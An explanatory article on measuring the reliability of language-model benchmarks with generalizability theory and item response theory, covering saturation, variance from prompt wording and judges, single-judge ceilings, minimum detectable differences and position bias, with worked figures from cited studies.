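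The count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of items with its square root, so that 400 items count as 20. They did this to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A 400-item benchmark whose top five models score between 88% and 90% gets an index of .96, which is "very high". With all 400 items counted, the index would be .44, or "moderate". When the researchers tested this change, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error by definition. The researchers found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but their sample included just four private benchmarks.

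A single coefficient can conceal saturation because it averages over all the models in the study. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at one level of ability, θ:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / [I(θ) × σ²(θ)]

Here σ²(θ) is the variance of ability across models, on the logit scale. The test information I(θ) is the sum over items of P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a model of ability θ answers the item correctly. An item contributes the most, .25, when P is .5, and almost nothing when P is near 1.

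Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test has 100 equally difficult items that an average model answers correctly 73% of the time.

| Ability (standard deviations above average) | Expected score | I(θ) | ρ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 19.7 | .95 |
| 1 | 88% | 10.5 | .90 |
| 2 | 95% | 4.5 | .78 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.8 | .43 |

If abilities are normally distributed, the reliability for the whole group is .93, which would look excellent in a report. But most readers want to compare the models in the bottom rows.

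Error bars in percentage points don't show this, because they get narrower near the ceiling. The standard error on this test is 5 points for a model at 50% and only 1.3 for one at 98%. But an advantage of half a logit is worth 12 points at 50% and only 0.7 at 98%, so the real difference shrinks faster than the error. Matching the precision of 100 items that the strongest model answers correctly half the time would take about 1,400 items of the old difficulty.

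The remaining failures may also come from faulty items rather than from the model. According to an OpenAI report cited by Akhtar and colleagues, the tests for many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, reject working solutions. When models score close to the maximum, such items can determine how they rank.

### Item response theory

The formula for ρ(θ) comes from item response theory, which models the probability of each answer separately. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use its three-parameter version:

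P = c + (1 − c) / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

The parameter c is the success rate of very weak models, for instance from guessing. The difficulty b is the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1, and the discrimination a determines how steeply P rises around that point. The table above uses the simplest case, with a = 1 and c = 0. An item is most informative for models whose ability is close to its difficulty, especially if its discrimination is high. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) illustrates this with items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text.

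Knowing each item's parameters makes adaptive testing possible. After every answer, Li and colleagues' program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the next question from the five most informative ones left. With 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, its estimates differed by an average of 0.157 from the ability estimated from the whole set, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. Generalizability theory can't be used to choose items this way, because σ²(mi) is one average over all items and all models. It can predict the error from 41 randomly chosen items, but it can't show which 41 to choose or which models they would measure poorly.

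Item response theory accounts for fewer sources of error than generalizability theory. Its usual standard error, 1/√I(θ), assumes that the item parameters are known and that models differ systematically only in a single ability. If a model is unusually good at one kind of question, the formula treats that as chance. Li and colleagues used 41 items to approximate the estimate from all 5,600 in HellaSwag, so any peculiarities of the full set carry over to the shorter test. The formula also omits variation from judges and prompt wordings, which a G study can estimate alongside variation from items.

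Estimating the item parameters also requires many models. Paquin and Jain's difficulty estimates were stable, correlating at .992 between two random halves of their 1,000 models, but few benchmarks have results for that many models. Wang doubts that so few questions can give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run.

NIST recommends logit mixed models, which combine the two methods by estimating variance components and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. A developer who wants harder items for frontier models therefore has to try them on models first.

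### More items of the same kind

Adding items brings a model's average closer to its universe score, but the universe contains only questions like those already in the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A thousand more AIME problems would measure performance on such problems very precisely, but would not show how well a model handles large numbers. Similarly, 78% of MMLU questions are outside STEM, and doubling the number of questions in every subject would not change that share.

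Adding a different kind of item widens the test but can lower Eρ². Models may rank in one order on competition problems and in another on proofs or long calculations, which increases σ²(mi) and reduces the variance that all the items share. A developer who selects items for a high coefficient, for example by dropping those that correlate weakly with the total score, may therefore produce a more precise test of a narrower skill.

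## Prompt wording, settings and repeated runs

A model receives each item in a prompt, with instructions that could be worded in different ways. The evaluator also chooses a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text, and often runs each item only once. If each model instead answers every item more than once under each of several wordings, an analyst can estimate five more variance components.

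| Component | What it measures | Can it change a ranking? | Does it shrink with more items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(w), wording severity | Some wordings lower every model's score | No | No |
| σ²(mw), model-by-wording | Some wordings suit particular models | Yes | No |
| σ²(iw), item-by-wording | A wording makes particular items harder for every model | No | Yes |
| σ²(miw), three-way | A wording helps one model on one item | Yes | Yes |
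| σ²(e), run-to-run noise | Identical calls give different scores | Yes | Yes |

Differences in how much each wording lowers scores cancel in a ranking only if all the models get the same wordings. They don't cancel on a leaderboard where developers submit scores from their own prompts. The model-by-wording interaction, σ²(mw), is the most troublesome component for a ranking because adding items to the benchmark doesn't reduce it. Similarly, a temperature that lowers all scores equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that lowers some models' scores more than others' can change it, however many items there are.

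### Messing's model of a score

Messing estimated these components in several kinds of evaluation. He has revised the paper repeatedly, with different judges and different results, and the figures in version 8, the newest, replace the earlier ones. His model of a single score is

Y = μ + i + w + t + j + iw + it + wt + ij + wj + c + e

Here t is the effect of temperature, j is the effect of the language model being varied, c is the effect specific to one combination of item, wording, temperature and language model, and e is the noise between identical calls. The equation describes one stage of an evaluation at a time. When language models grade answers, j is the judge's effect, and an "item" is a question together with one model's answer to it. MMLU needs no judge, so j is the effect of the model being tested.

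Items and wordings are random because a benchmark could have used other questions or other phrasings of the instructions, and Messing wants the average over those alternatives. Temperature and j are fixed because researchers choose their values deliberately and usually include too few to estimate a variance well. The effect of temperature is also too uneven to predict results at untested values. Studies that Messing cites found that accuracy changed little up to a temperature of about 1.0 and fell sharply somewhere above it, at a point that depends on model size.

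For an average over n(i) items, n(w) wordings, n(j) judges and n(r) runs at one temperature, the projected error variance is

[σ²(i) + σ²(it)]/n(i) + [σ²(w) + σ²(wt)]/n(w) + σ²(j)/n(j) + σ²(iw)/[n(i)n(w)] + σ²(ij)/[n(i)n(j)] + σ²(wj)/[n(w)n(j)] + σ²(c)/[n(i)n(w)n(j)] + σ²(e)/[n(i)n(w)n(j)n(r)]

This is the absolute error of a grand mean, not the error in a ranking.

Messing treats judges as a fixed facet but keeps σ²(j)/n(j) in the formula to show how much the result depends on the chosen panel. Messing calculates σ²(j) as the variance among the panel's judges, dividing by n(j) rather than n(j) − 1. With three judges, this gives two thirds of the usual sample variance, so generalizing to other judges requires multiplying the term by 1.5.

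### How much each source contributed

For the main judging analysis, Messing took 36 test questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and collected answers from four models. Three answers were missing, which left 141 items. Three judging models each marked every item safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgments. About 94% of the judgments were "safe".

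The table gives each source's share of the error variance of the grand mean. The two middle columns come from similar experiments in which three judges assessed the political slant of 150 items, either by rating answers from 1 to 5 or by choosing between two answers. In the MMLU column, "judge" means the model being tested.

| Source | Safety | Slant, ratings | Slant, pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
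| Judge | 43.8% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 25.0% |
| Item, within its category | 20.8% | 27.0% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 13.8% |
| Wording | under 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 14.7% |

In the safety data, the judges differed mainly in overall strictness, but they also disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Wording had almost no effect on average, but the same wording made some judges relatively stricter and others more lenient, and this wording-by-judge interaction accounted for 12.4% of the variance. A researcher who tested the five wordings on only one judge could not have distinguished this interaction from a general wording effect. When the judges chose between pairs of answers, the order in which they saw the two answers accounted for another 20.9%.

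Run-to-run noise made up at most half a percent in any column, but only because these designs average over so many calls. In a single safety judgment, noise accounted for 21% of the variance and judge strictness for 0.8%. The formula divides the noise by 50,760 and the strictness by 3, so strictness ends up contributing more than noise.

These shares also indicate where to spend money. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one judge, one wording and one run cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

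Because the safety verdicts and MMLU answers are scored 0 or 1, Messing refitted both on the logit scale. The judge share in the safety data rose from 43.8% to 70.7%, and the item-by-judge share fell from 16.7% to 4.3%. When nearly everything is judged safe, a small difference between judges in percentage points is a large one in logits. In MMLU, the wording share rose from 14.7% to 35.7%, while the item share fell to 23.4%. This makes wording the largest source of variance on the logit scale, although Messing writes that items dominate on both scales.

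Disagreement between configurations can also show which verdicts to distrust. In another experiment, three judges and nine people classified 50 answers about political institutions by which country each answer favoured. The judges' verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of the answers where the verdicts varied least across configurations, but only 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised overall agreement with the human majority from 76.3% to 80.2%.

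### Wording and the order of the models

The percentages for MMLU are for the average score, but the published components also let us calculate the error in a ranking. Three models answered 200 questions under five wordings, at three temperatures, eight times each. The components were .028 for model-by-item, .002 for model-by-wording, .012 for particular combinations, and .019 for run-to-run noise. Dividing each component by the relevant numbers of conditions gives the error in the gap between two models.

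| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |

The .002 component is by far the smallest of the four, but it is the only one that averaging over the 200 questions doesn't reduce. Ten times as many questions would therefore barely reduce the error, while using five wordings would halve it. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only three models and five wordings. Messing notes that wording had small effects on two of the three models, so the third probably contributes most of the component. A comparison between the other two would then be more precise than the table suggests.

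Messing also used the MMLU data to compare three ways of using a fixed number of model calls. The first used one wording and ran each question three times. The second ran each question once and so covered more questions. The third followed a D study, adding questions first and then, once all 200 were in use, adding wordings. With a large number of calls, the third strategy's error was half that of the first, and its 95% intervals contained the correct value at least 98% of the time, compared with 91–93% for the first. The small pool affects this result, because an evaluator with the whole of MMLU could keep adding questions for much longer.

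### Why more items can make an interval less trustworthy

Testing with only one prompt wording or temperature affects an interval the same way as using only one judge. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't bring it closer to the average score over all acceptable configurations.

Messing simulated this with variances of about .12 for everything that differs from item to item and .045 for the choice of wording, judge and temperature. The standard error from items is then about .08 with 20 items and .008 with 2,000, but the chosen configuration is typically about .2 away from the average across configurations either way. As the number of items rose, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained this average fell from 45% to 5%. Including wording in the analysis raised coverage to about 52%, adding judges raised it to 84%, and adding temperature restored it to 95%. Messing had enlarged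 some of these effects to make each step visible, so the 5% is an illustration, not an estimate for real benchmarks.

The Chatbot Arena data show a milder version of this effect. Three judges scored 4,676 comparisons under five prompt wordings. Intervals based on a single judge and wording had their nominal coverage with 100 comparisons, but coverage fell to 79% with 2,000. Intervals that included the other variance components kept coverage at 95% or above. The target value was the average over the same judges and wordings, so this test measures precision, not agreement with human voters.

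Item-only intervals were much less reliable for some tasks than for others. Messing checked whether the interval from each of the 45 single configurations in each of the four analyses contained the target mean. It did for 93% of configurations in MMLU, 80% in the safety data, 42% for the slant ratings and 27% for the paired choices. Correcting the intervals left MMLU at 93% and raised the others to 93%, 89% and 56%. Coverage for the paired choices stayed low because the judges had to choose one answer even when the two hardly differed. Another model, which was allowed to declare ties, did so for about 85% of the pairs. Coverage can also stay too low after correction when a study has few prompt wordings. With three, it was 80–90% unless Messing used simulated (bootstrap) intervals. He adds that even a correct interval can't show whether the items cover the intended domain.

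### Reporting the best of several attempts

Someone who can try many configurations or model variants can use the same variation to report a higher score. If 27 equally good variants differ in score only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. According to Singh and colleagues, whom Messing cites, companies privately tested dozens of variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score.

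Averaging scores over several configurations reduces the reward for repeated attempts but doesn't remove it. In Messing's simulation, reporting the best of 27 variants added 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale when scores came from a single configuration, and 32 points when they were averaged over several. Against an otherwise equal opponent, a 56-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of the votes, and a 32-point lead to about 55%.

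### How different the wordings are

A wording component depends on which wordings the study included. In an earlier version of the paper, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Messing treated the resulting estimate as a lower bound because machine-written paraphrases may resemble one another more than instructions written by different researchers. Most of the wordings in version 8 also change how the task is framed, so the newer estimate should be larger than strict paraphrases would give. It would probably be larger still if the answer format had also varied, since Sclar and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that formatting alone could move accuracy by up to 76 points.

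*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests language models that judge how AI agents use software tools. Changing the format of the judge's instructions shifted the results by more than five percentage points for one pairing of judge and agent model, whereas changing the temperature shifted one judge's results by at most 0.6 points. With a second pairing, the format effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a constant to every score.

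The 0.6 points come from averages over 3,771 records. Individual verdicts could change much more often than that if changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### What repeated runs can and can't reveal

With n(r) runs of every item under one wording, the part of relative error due to items and runs is

[σ²(mi) + σ²(e)/n(r)] / n(i)

The noise term depends only on the total number of answers, n(i) × n(r), while the interaction shrinks only with the number of items. So for the same number of answers, new items are always at least as good as repeats. Repeats may still be worth having, because good items can be expensive to write. Suppose that .12, the single-run model-by-item component of the invented benchmark, consists of .02 real interaction and .10 noise, roughly the split Wang found on MATH500. Relative error is .0012 with 100 items run once, .00045 with the same items run four times,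 and .0003 with 400 different items run once. If the component were instead .10 interaction and .02 noise, running the 100 items four times would lower relative error only to .00105.

Kishore's tutorial shows that consistent repeated ratings can hide disagreement between judges. In its simulated ratings of learners' requests, each combination of judge and prompt wording rated every request five times. Krippendorff's alpha, which measured agreement between the five ratings, was between .91 and .94, which researchers normally regard as excellent. But disagreement between judges about which requests were appropriate (the response-by-judge component) had a variance of .154, or 9.5% of the total, compared with .108, or 6.7%, for run-to-run noise.

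The components explain both results. The variance for real differences between requests is 1.089, and the three interactions of requests with wordings and judges add .278. Repeats by one judge under one wording reproduce its peculiarities every time, so the calculation counts the interactions as signal:

(1.089 + .278) / (1.089 + .278 + .108) = .93

For someone who would accept another judge or wording, the interactions are error:

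1.089 / (1.089 + .278 + .108) = .74

Five runs of one combination of judge and wording raise the second figure only to .78, while four calls spread over two judges and two wordings raise it to .88. Because Kishore chose the variances, the example shows that repeated runs can agree closely despite a larger source of error, but not how common this is.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade real essays, found that at a temperature of 0.7, nine of twelve judges reached a dependability index of .80 with a single grading, and the other three needed two. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but shifted the judges' severity by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000. Consistency between repeats therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, and lowering the temperature does little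 to correct a judge that is too strict.

A temperature of zero has a similar drawback when models answer questions. The model then always picks the most probable next piece of text, and Messing points out that the result may not be typical of the answers it would otherwise give. Because repeated runs produce nearly the same text, an unlucky answer looks like a stable property of the model on that item. Output can still vary at a temperature of zero. Yuan and colleagues, whom Messing cites, found that technical details such as numerical precision could then shift accuracy by up to nine points.

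### Consistency on easy questions

An average can also hide unreliability that matters to users. A model that is right 97% of the time may still be unsuitable for an automated process that calls it thousands of times a day. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured such unreliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. Questions in a family differ in names, clause order or image details, and sometimes in their correct answer, so they are closely related items rather than rewordings of one item.

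The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which is the chance of being right on all four tries at each of the four questions in a family (16 answers). The last column below shows what that chance would be if success on one question were independent of success on the others.

| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | Four tries, whole family | Expected if independent |
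|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |

Most of the drop comes from small failure rates compounding. The strict measure therefore widens the gaps between models but hardly changes their order, and only two pairs of neighbours among the 18 swap places. It is still the right figure for a user who needs every answer to be correct.

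On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. More runs would average out only the second half. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail others in the same family; the correlation within families was .09 to .20 for the top twelve models. Four questions from one family therefore give about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent ones, by the formula for related items. Different models often failed the same member of a family. In one case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly succeeded on the other three, which suggests that a small change had made the question harder for nearly all the models.

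Kelly and colleagues did not estimate variance components for models, items or runs. They kept a question only if at least one model in a development panel had failed it at least once in four tries, so the failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody answered the variants or repeated a question, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

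### Effort, scaffolds and computing resources

Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Kelly and colleagues tested models at several levels and found a strong interaction between model and setting. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon on the strict family measure by 92.4% to 85.8%. At low effort, Astra's score drops by at least 18 points while Neon's changes by no more than about one point, so their order reverses. Each company defines its own effort levels, so it is hard to say what testing two models at the same setting would mean.

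For AI agents, the scaffold is part of the configuration too. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks for agents, under six different resource limits. As the limits loosened, the share of attempts that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose. Such limits can also change a ranking if one model's solutions need more memory or processing power than another's.

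## Judges: how much depends on who scores the answers

Multiple-choice answers can be scored with a key, but essays, conversations and summaries need a judge, and developers often use another language model. As with prompt wordings, differences in general severity, σ²(j), cancel in a ranking if the same judges score every model. The model-by-judge interaction, σ²(mj), doesn't cancel, and it is large when judges favour different models.

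In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer each of the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, then used the same five models to score all the answers from 1 to 10. Each judge column below shows that judge's average scores.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
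| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Gemini is a lenient judge and GPT is a strict one, and the average scores they give differ by 1.4 points. This difference alone wouldn't change how the models rank. But GPT scores its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini's, while the other four judges all score Gemini's higher. Qwen ties for first place when it scores the answers itself, but ranks last with every other judge.

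Running the earlier ANOVA steps on these 25 averages gives σ²(m) = .44, σ²(j) = .34 and σ²(mj) = .33. About half of the variation between judges would therefore not affect a ranking.

### How the judge comes to dominate an average

Zhu and colleagues analyzed one model at a time. The model is still the object of measurement, but each analysis includes only one, so there is no σ²(m) and the results describe the level of the model's score rather than its rank. The table shows their variance components for Qwen's answers, first for a single score and then for an average over 80 questions with one answer each and one judge.

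| Source | Single score | Average over 80 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | .019 |
| New answer to the same question | .266 | .003 |
| Judge | .947 | .947 |
| Residual | 1.486 | .019 |

In a single score, the choice of question is the largest source of error. Averaging over 80 questions divides the question component by 80 but doesn't reduce the judge component, because the same judge scored all 80 answers. The judge component therefore makes up 96% of the error variance in the average. That share is above 94% for each of the five models.

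The judge component in this analysis includes both severity and preferences for particular models, because one model's scores aren't enough to separate them. In a ranking, only the preference part would remain, which is the σ²(mj) of .33 in the first table. That is still about eight times the sum of the other three sources in the right-hand column.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on rankings by repeatedly drawing one judge at random and comparing its winner with the whole panel's. The winners differed in 51% of draws with five judge calls per question, and still in about half with fifty. On MindEval, a benchmark of conversations about mental health, they differed in only about 20% of draws, because four of the five judges picked the same winner as the panel.

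Their remedy is to rotate the judges through the answers, so each judge scores an equal share of every model's work. This takes no more calls than using one judge throughout. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, the winner under rotation differed from the panel's in 20% of draws, compared with 27% when all five judges scored the same answer and 33% when judges were assigned at random. The questions need shuffling first, because a rotation that lined up with their order could give one judge too many from the same category.

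Rotating the judges recovers this panel's verdict with few scores. If other judges would also be acceptable, the result still has an error variance of σ²(mj)/5, however many answers the five judges score.

### The single-judge ceiling

With one judge, the formula for relative error becomes

σ²(δ) = σ²(mj) + [σ²(mi) + σ²(mij) + σ²(e)/n(r)] / n(i)

As the number of items grows without limit, everything in the square brackets shrinks to nothing and only σ²(mj) is left. The generalizability coefficient then approaches

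Eρ² → σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

This limit is the single-judge ceiling. More items or runs bring a benchmark closer to it but can't raise it. For the five models above, the ceiling is .44 / (.44 + .33) = .57. It would be .77 without Qwen, the smallest model, as a judge. Both figures are rough because they are based on five models. With several judges, σ²(mj) in the formula becomes σ²(mj)/n(j).

Anand measured the ceiling on a larger scale. The object of measurement was a system (a model combined with a prompt configuration), so m stands for a system here. On three public item sets, 42 systems answered 17 to 42 questions each. Anand also built a fourth set of 30 questions and tested 36 of the systems on it, plus repeat samples. Nine judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, under the same general instructions.

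Six of the judges were current models from OpenAI and Anthropic at three levels of capability, and Anand treats the results from these six as the main result. Anand also added an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of a current judge from another provider to see how much the choice of panel matters. The judge counts below are for a coefficient of .80 with 30 items and three runs.

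| Item set | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's own set | .93 | 1 | .75 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | .92 | 1 | .79 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .83 | 3 | .71 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | .80 | 5 | .60 | 25 |

MT-Bench's ceiling with the six current judges is .798 before rounding, just below the conventional threshold of .80, but its interval runs from .68 to .87. With all nine judges, every ceiling is below .80. Users therefore learn little about a benchmark from a coefficient unless they know which judges it covers.

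A second copy of a current judge hardly counted as another judge, because it disagreed with the original only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models disagreed with each other.

These ceilings have several limitations. The six current judges come from only two companies, and the Arena-Hard figures are based on 17 items. About 15% of the answers were cut off at the length limit, which penalised wordy systems. Stored replies at first hid the run-to-run noise, a problem found only because Anand had logged an identifier for each response.

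Near the ceiling, the number of items needed rises steeply. When Anand scored MT-Bench using the benchmark's own instructions, the ceiling was again .798. One judge would need 77 items to reach .75 and 209 to reach .78, and could never reach .80. With 30 items, two judges would reach .75 and three would reach .78. Anand's best designs for a given number of judge calls always used a single run, and they added judges as the number of calls grew. On MT-Bench, the best design used 30 items and 4 judges for 120 calls, and 108 items and 10 judges for 1,080 calls.

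### The minimum detectable difference

A coefficient doesn't tell a reader whether a lead of 0.2 points means anything. The minimum detectable difference (MDD) is more direct. It is the smallest observed gap between two models that would be significant at the 95% level:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

A true gap of this size would reach significance about half the time, because the observed gap would by chance fall below the threshold as often as above it. To be detected four times out of five, the true gap would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

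Anand could estimate the MDD to within about 7%, much more precisely than Eρ², because the MDD doesn't contain the imprecisely estimated σ²(m). But this interval applies to judges like those in the study. Dropping three of the nine judges changed the ceilings a great deal, so a different panel could easily change the MDD by more than 7%.

On MT-Bench with one judge and one run, the MDD is 0.63 points out of 5 with 30 items, 0.54 with all 80 and about 0.47 with unlimited items. Neighbouring systems in the top ten of an item set differed by about 0.01 points, and a single judge would put two neighbours in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

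Anand compared these thresholds with 60 improvements that papers had reported on rating scales. After conversion to the 0–5 scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points. The 17 improvements on MT-Bench, the only benchmark with enough cases for a direct comparison, had a median of 0.17, and all were below 0.54. The improvements may be real, but an evaluation with this much error couldn't show that they are.

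The threshold of 0.54 is probably too high for many of these papers. Anand calculated it with all nine judges. The ceiling for the six current judges would imply an MDD of about 0.4 if the spread between systems stayed the same. Using MT-Bench's own instructions also lowers the MDD slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched data with 30 items. Many papers also compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge probably reacts to both similarly, so part of the interaction would cancel, but the formula treats the two as unrelated. Anand had no matching thresholds for the other 43 improvements and regards the estimate that 60% to 73% of all 60 fall short as an upper bound.

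### Changing the scoring method

The ceiling also depends on how the judges score. MT-Bench's own protocol uses more specific instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 items and 8 judges, switching from the general instructions to this protocol raised the share of variance due to systems from 4.8% to 8.4% and the ceiling from .62 to .80. The number of judges needed for a coefficient of .80 fell from 18 to 3. The protocol changed three things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Anand also tried it on only one benchmark.

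Anand also tested pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The single-judge ceiling was .986, with an interval from .93 to 1.00, and it was still .95 to .97 after Anand left out the models from 2023. The test was small, with 11 systems and 19 items left after incomplete cases were removed, and another opponent might give different results.

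One judge may be unable to separate similar systems even when the ceiling is near 1. The win rates in this test ranged from 10% to 87%, a spread far larger than the judges' disagreement. With one judge and the 805 items of AlpacaEval 2, the MDD was still 9.8 percentage points. The median of 53 published win-rate improvements was 7.0 points, and 37 of them were too small to detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes. The published components imply that most of the remaining error comes from the choice of judge, because unlimited items would lower the MDD only to about 9.2 points. A second judge would lower it to 7.1 with the same 805 items. Anand instead attributes the undetectable improvements to the limited number of items.

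Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If every system's answer came first and all benefited equally, the ranking would stay the same, but every win rate against the opponent would be inflated. The advantage also varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, and this variation can change the ranking. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes both problems but requires twice as many judgments. In Anand's audit, only 15.9% of papers that compared judged systems controlled for order.

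Position bias differs in size and direction from judge to judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, across 21 judges on MT-Bench, the first answer's win rate was 0.2 to 19.2 points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, was off by 12.5 points. Some judges prefer the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 87% of the cases where order influenced its verdict. A correction measured on one judge therefore can't safely be applied to another.

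In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges had to pick the better of two summaries, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A judge that chose at random would reverse 50%, so some of the reversals may come from guessing between summaries of similar quality rather than from bias.

Better items can also raise the ceiling by increasing σ²(m). Anand wrote 71 candidate questions, had a judge from outside the panel score five systems on them, and kept the 38 that separated the systems most. The main study used 30 of these, and their σ²(m) was .456, compared with .044 on MT-Bench. The interactions also grew, because questions that separate systems well tend to rank them in different orders. Relative to the spread between systems, the MDD was smaller than MT-Bench's but larger than Arena-Hard's.

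The screening also worked less well for frontier models. Among the ten mentioned earlier, differences between systems accounted for 1.9% of the variance on these questions, compared with 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Anand offers the set as a measuring instrument and doesn't claim it represents any kind of task.

### Judges of essays and company calls

The distinction between severity and interaction also matters when the judges score people's writing. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) studied 30 learners of Chinese at US colleges, with the student as the object of measurement. Each student wrote two stories from pictures and two replies to emails for tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two trained people and seven language models scored all 120 texts.

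With two tasks of each kind and two judges, the coefficient was .81 when people judged and .71 when models did. The models differed less in severity than the people did, but this doesn't improve a ranking. The models also disagreed far more about individual texts: the variance of the three-way interaction of student, task and judge was .31 for stories and .40 for emails, compared with .07 and .09 for people.

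That component shrinks as students write more texts, so it doesn't affect the ceiling. Song and colleagues' components imply ceilings of .79 for stories and .94 for emails when the single judge is a language model. When the judge is a person, the ceilings are .83 for stories and .90 for emails. Most of the models' disadvantage would therefore disappear if students wrote many more texts. However, the human figures depend on only two people, and four of the seven models were versions of ChatGPT.

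Agreement between judges on a single task can make them look more useful than they are. Two language models' scores on the same email task correlated at .65 on average, but the coefficient for one judge and one email task was only .29 once Song and colleagues also counted the choice of task as a source of error.

In panels that mix people and models, the weighting of scores also matters. One person and two models ranked students more reliably than three models did. But for emails, one person and one model did better than one person and two models, because a simple average gave the two models two thirds of the weight.

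In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), the object of measurement is an earnings call, in which a company's managers answer questions from financial analysts. Seven language models from different developers acted as judges and scored 1,946 calls on 13 measures. The coefficients below are for scores averaged across all seven models.

| Measure | Variance due to calls | Eρ² | Φ |
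|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | .97 | .95 |
| Integrity | 13% | .76 | .51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | .49 | .22 |
| Average of the 13 measures | 34% | .84 | .72 |

On average, differences in the judges' severity accounted for another 33% of the variance. The remaining 32% combines the call-by-judge interaction with noise. Averaging over the judges made the ranking of the calls fairly stable on most measures, but the level of the scores still depended on which models were in the panel. In regressions of stock returns on the scores, some of the estimated effects changed sign depending on the judge.

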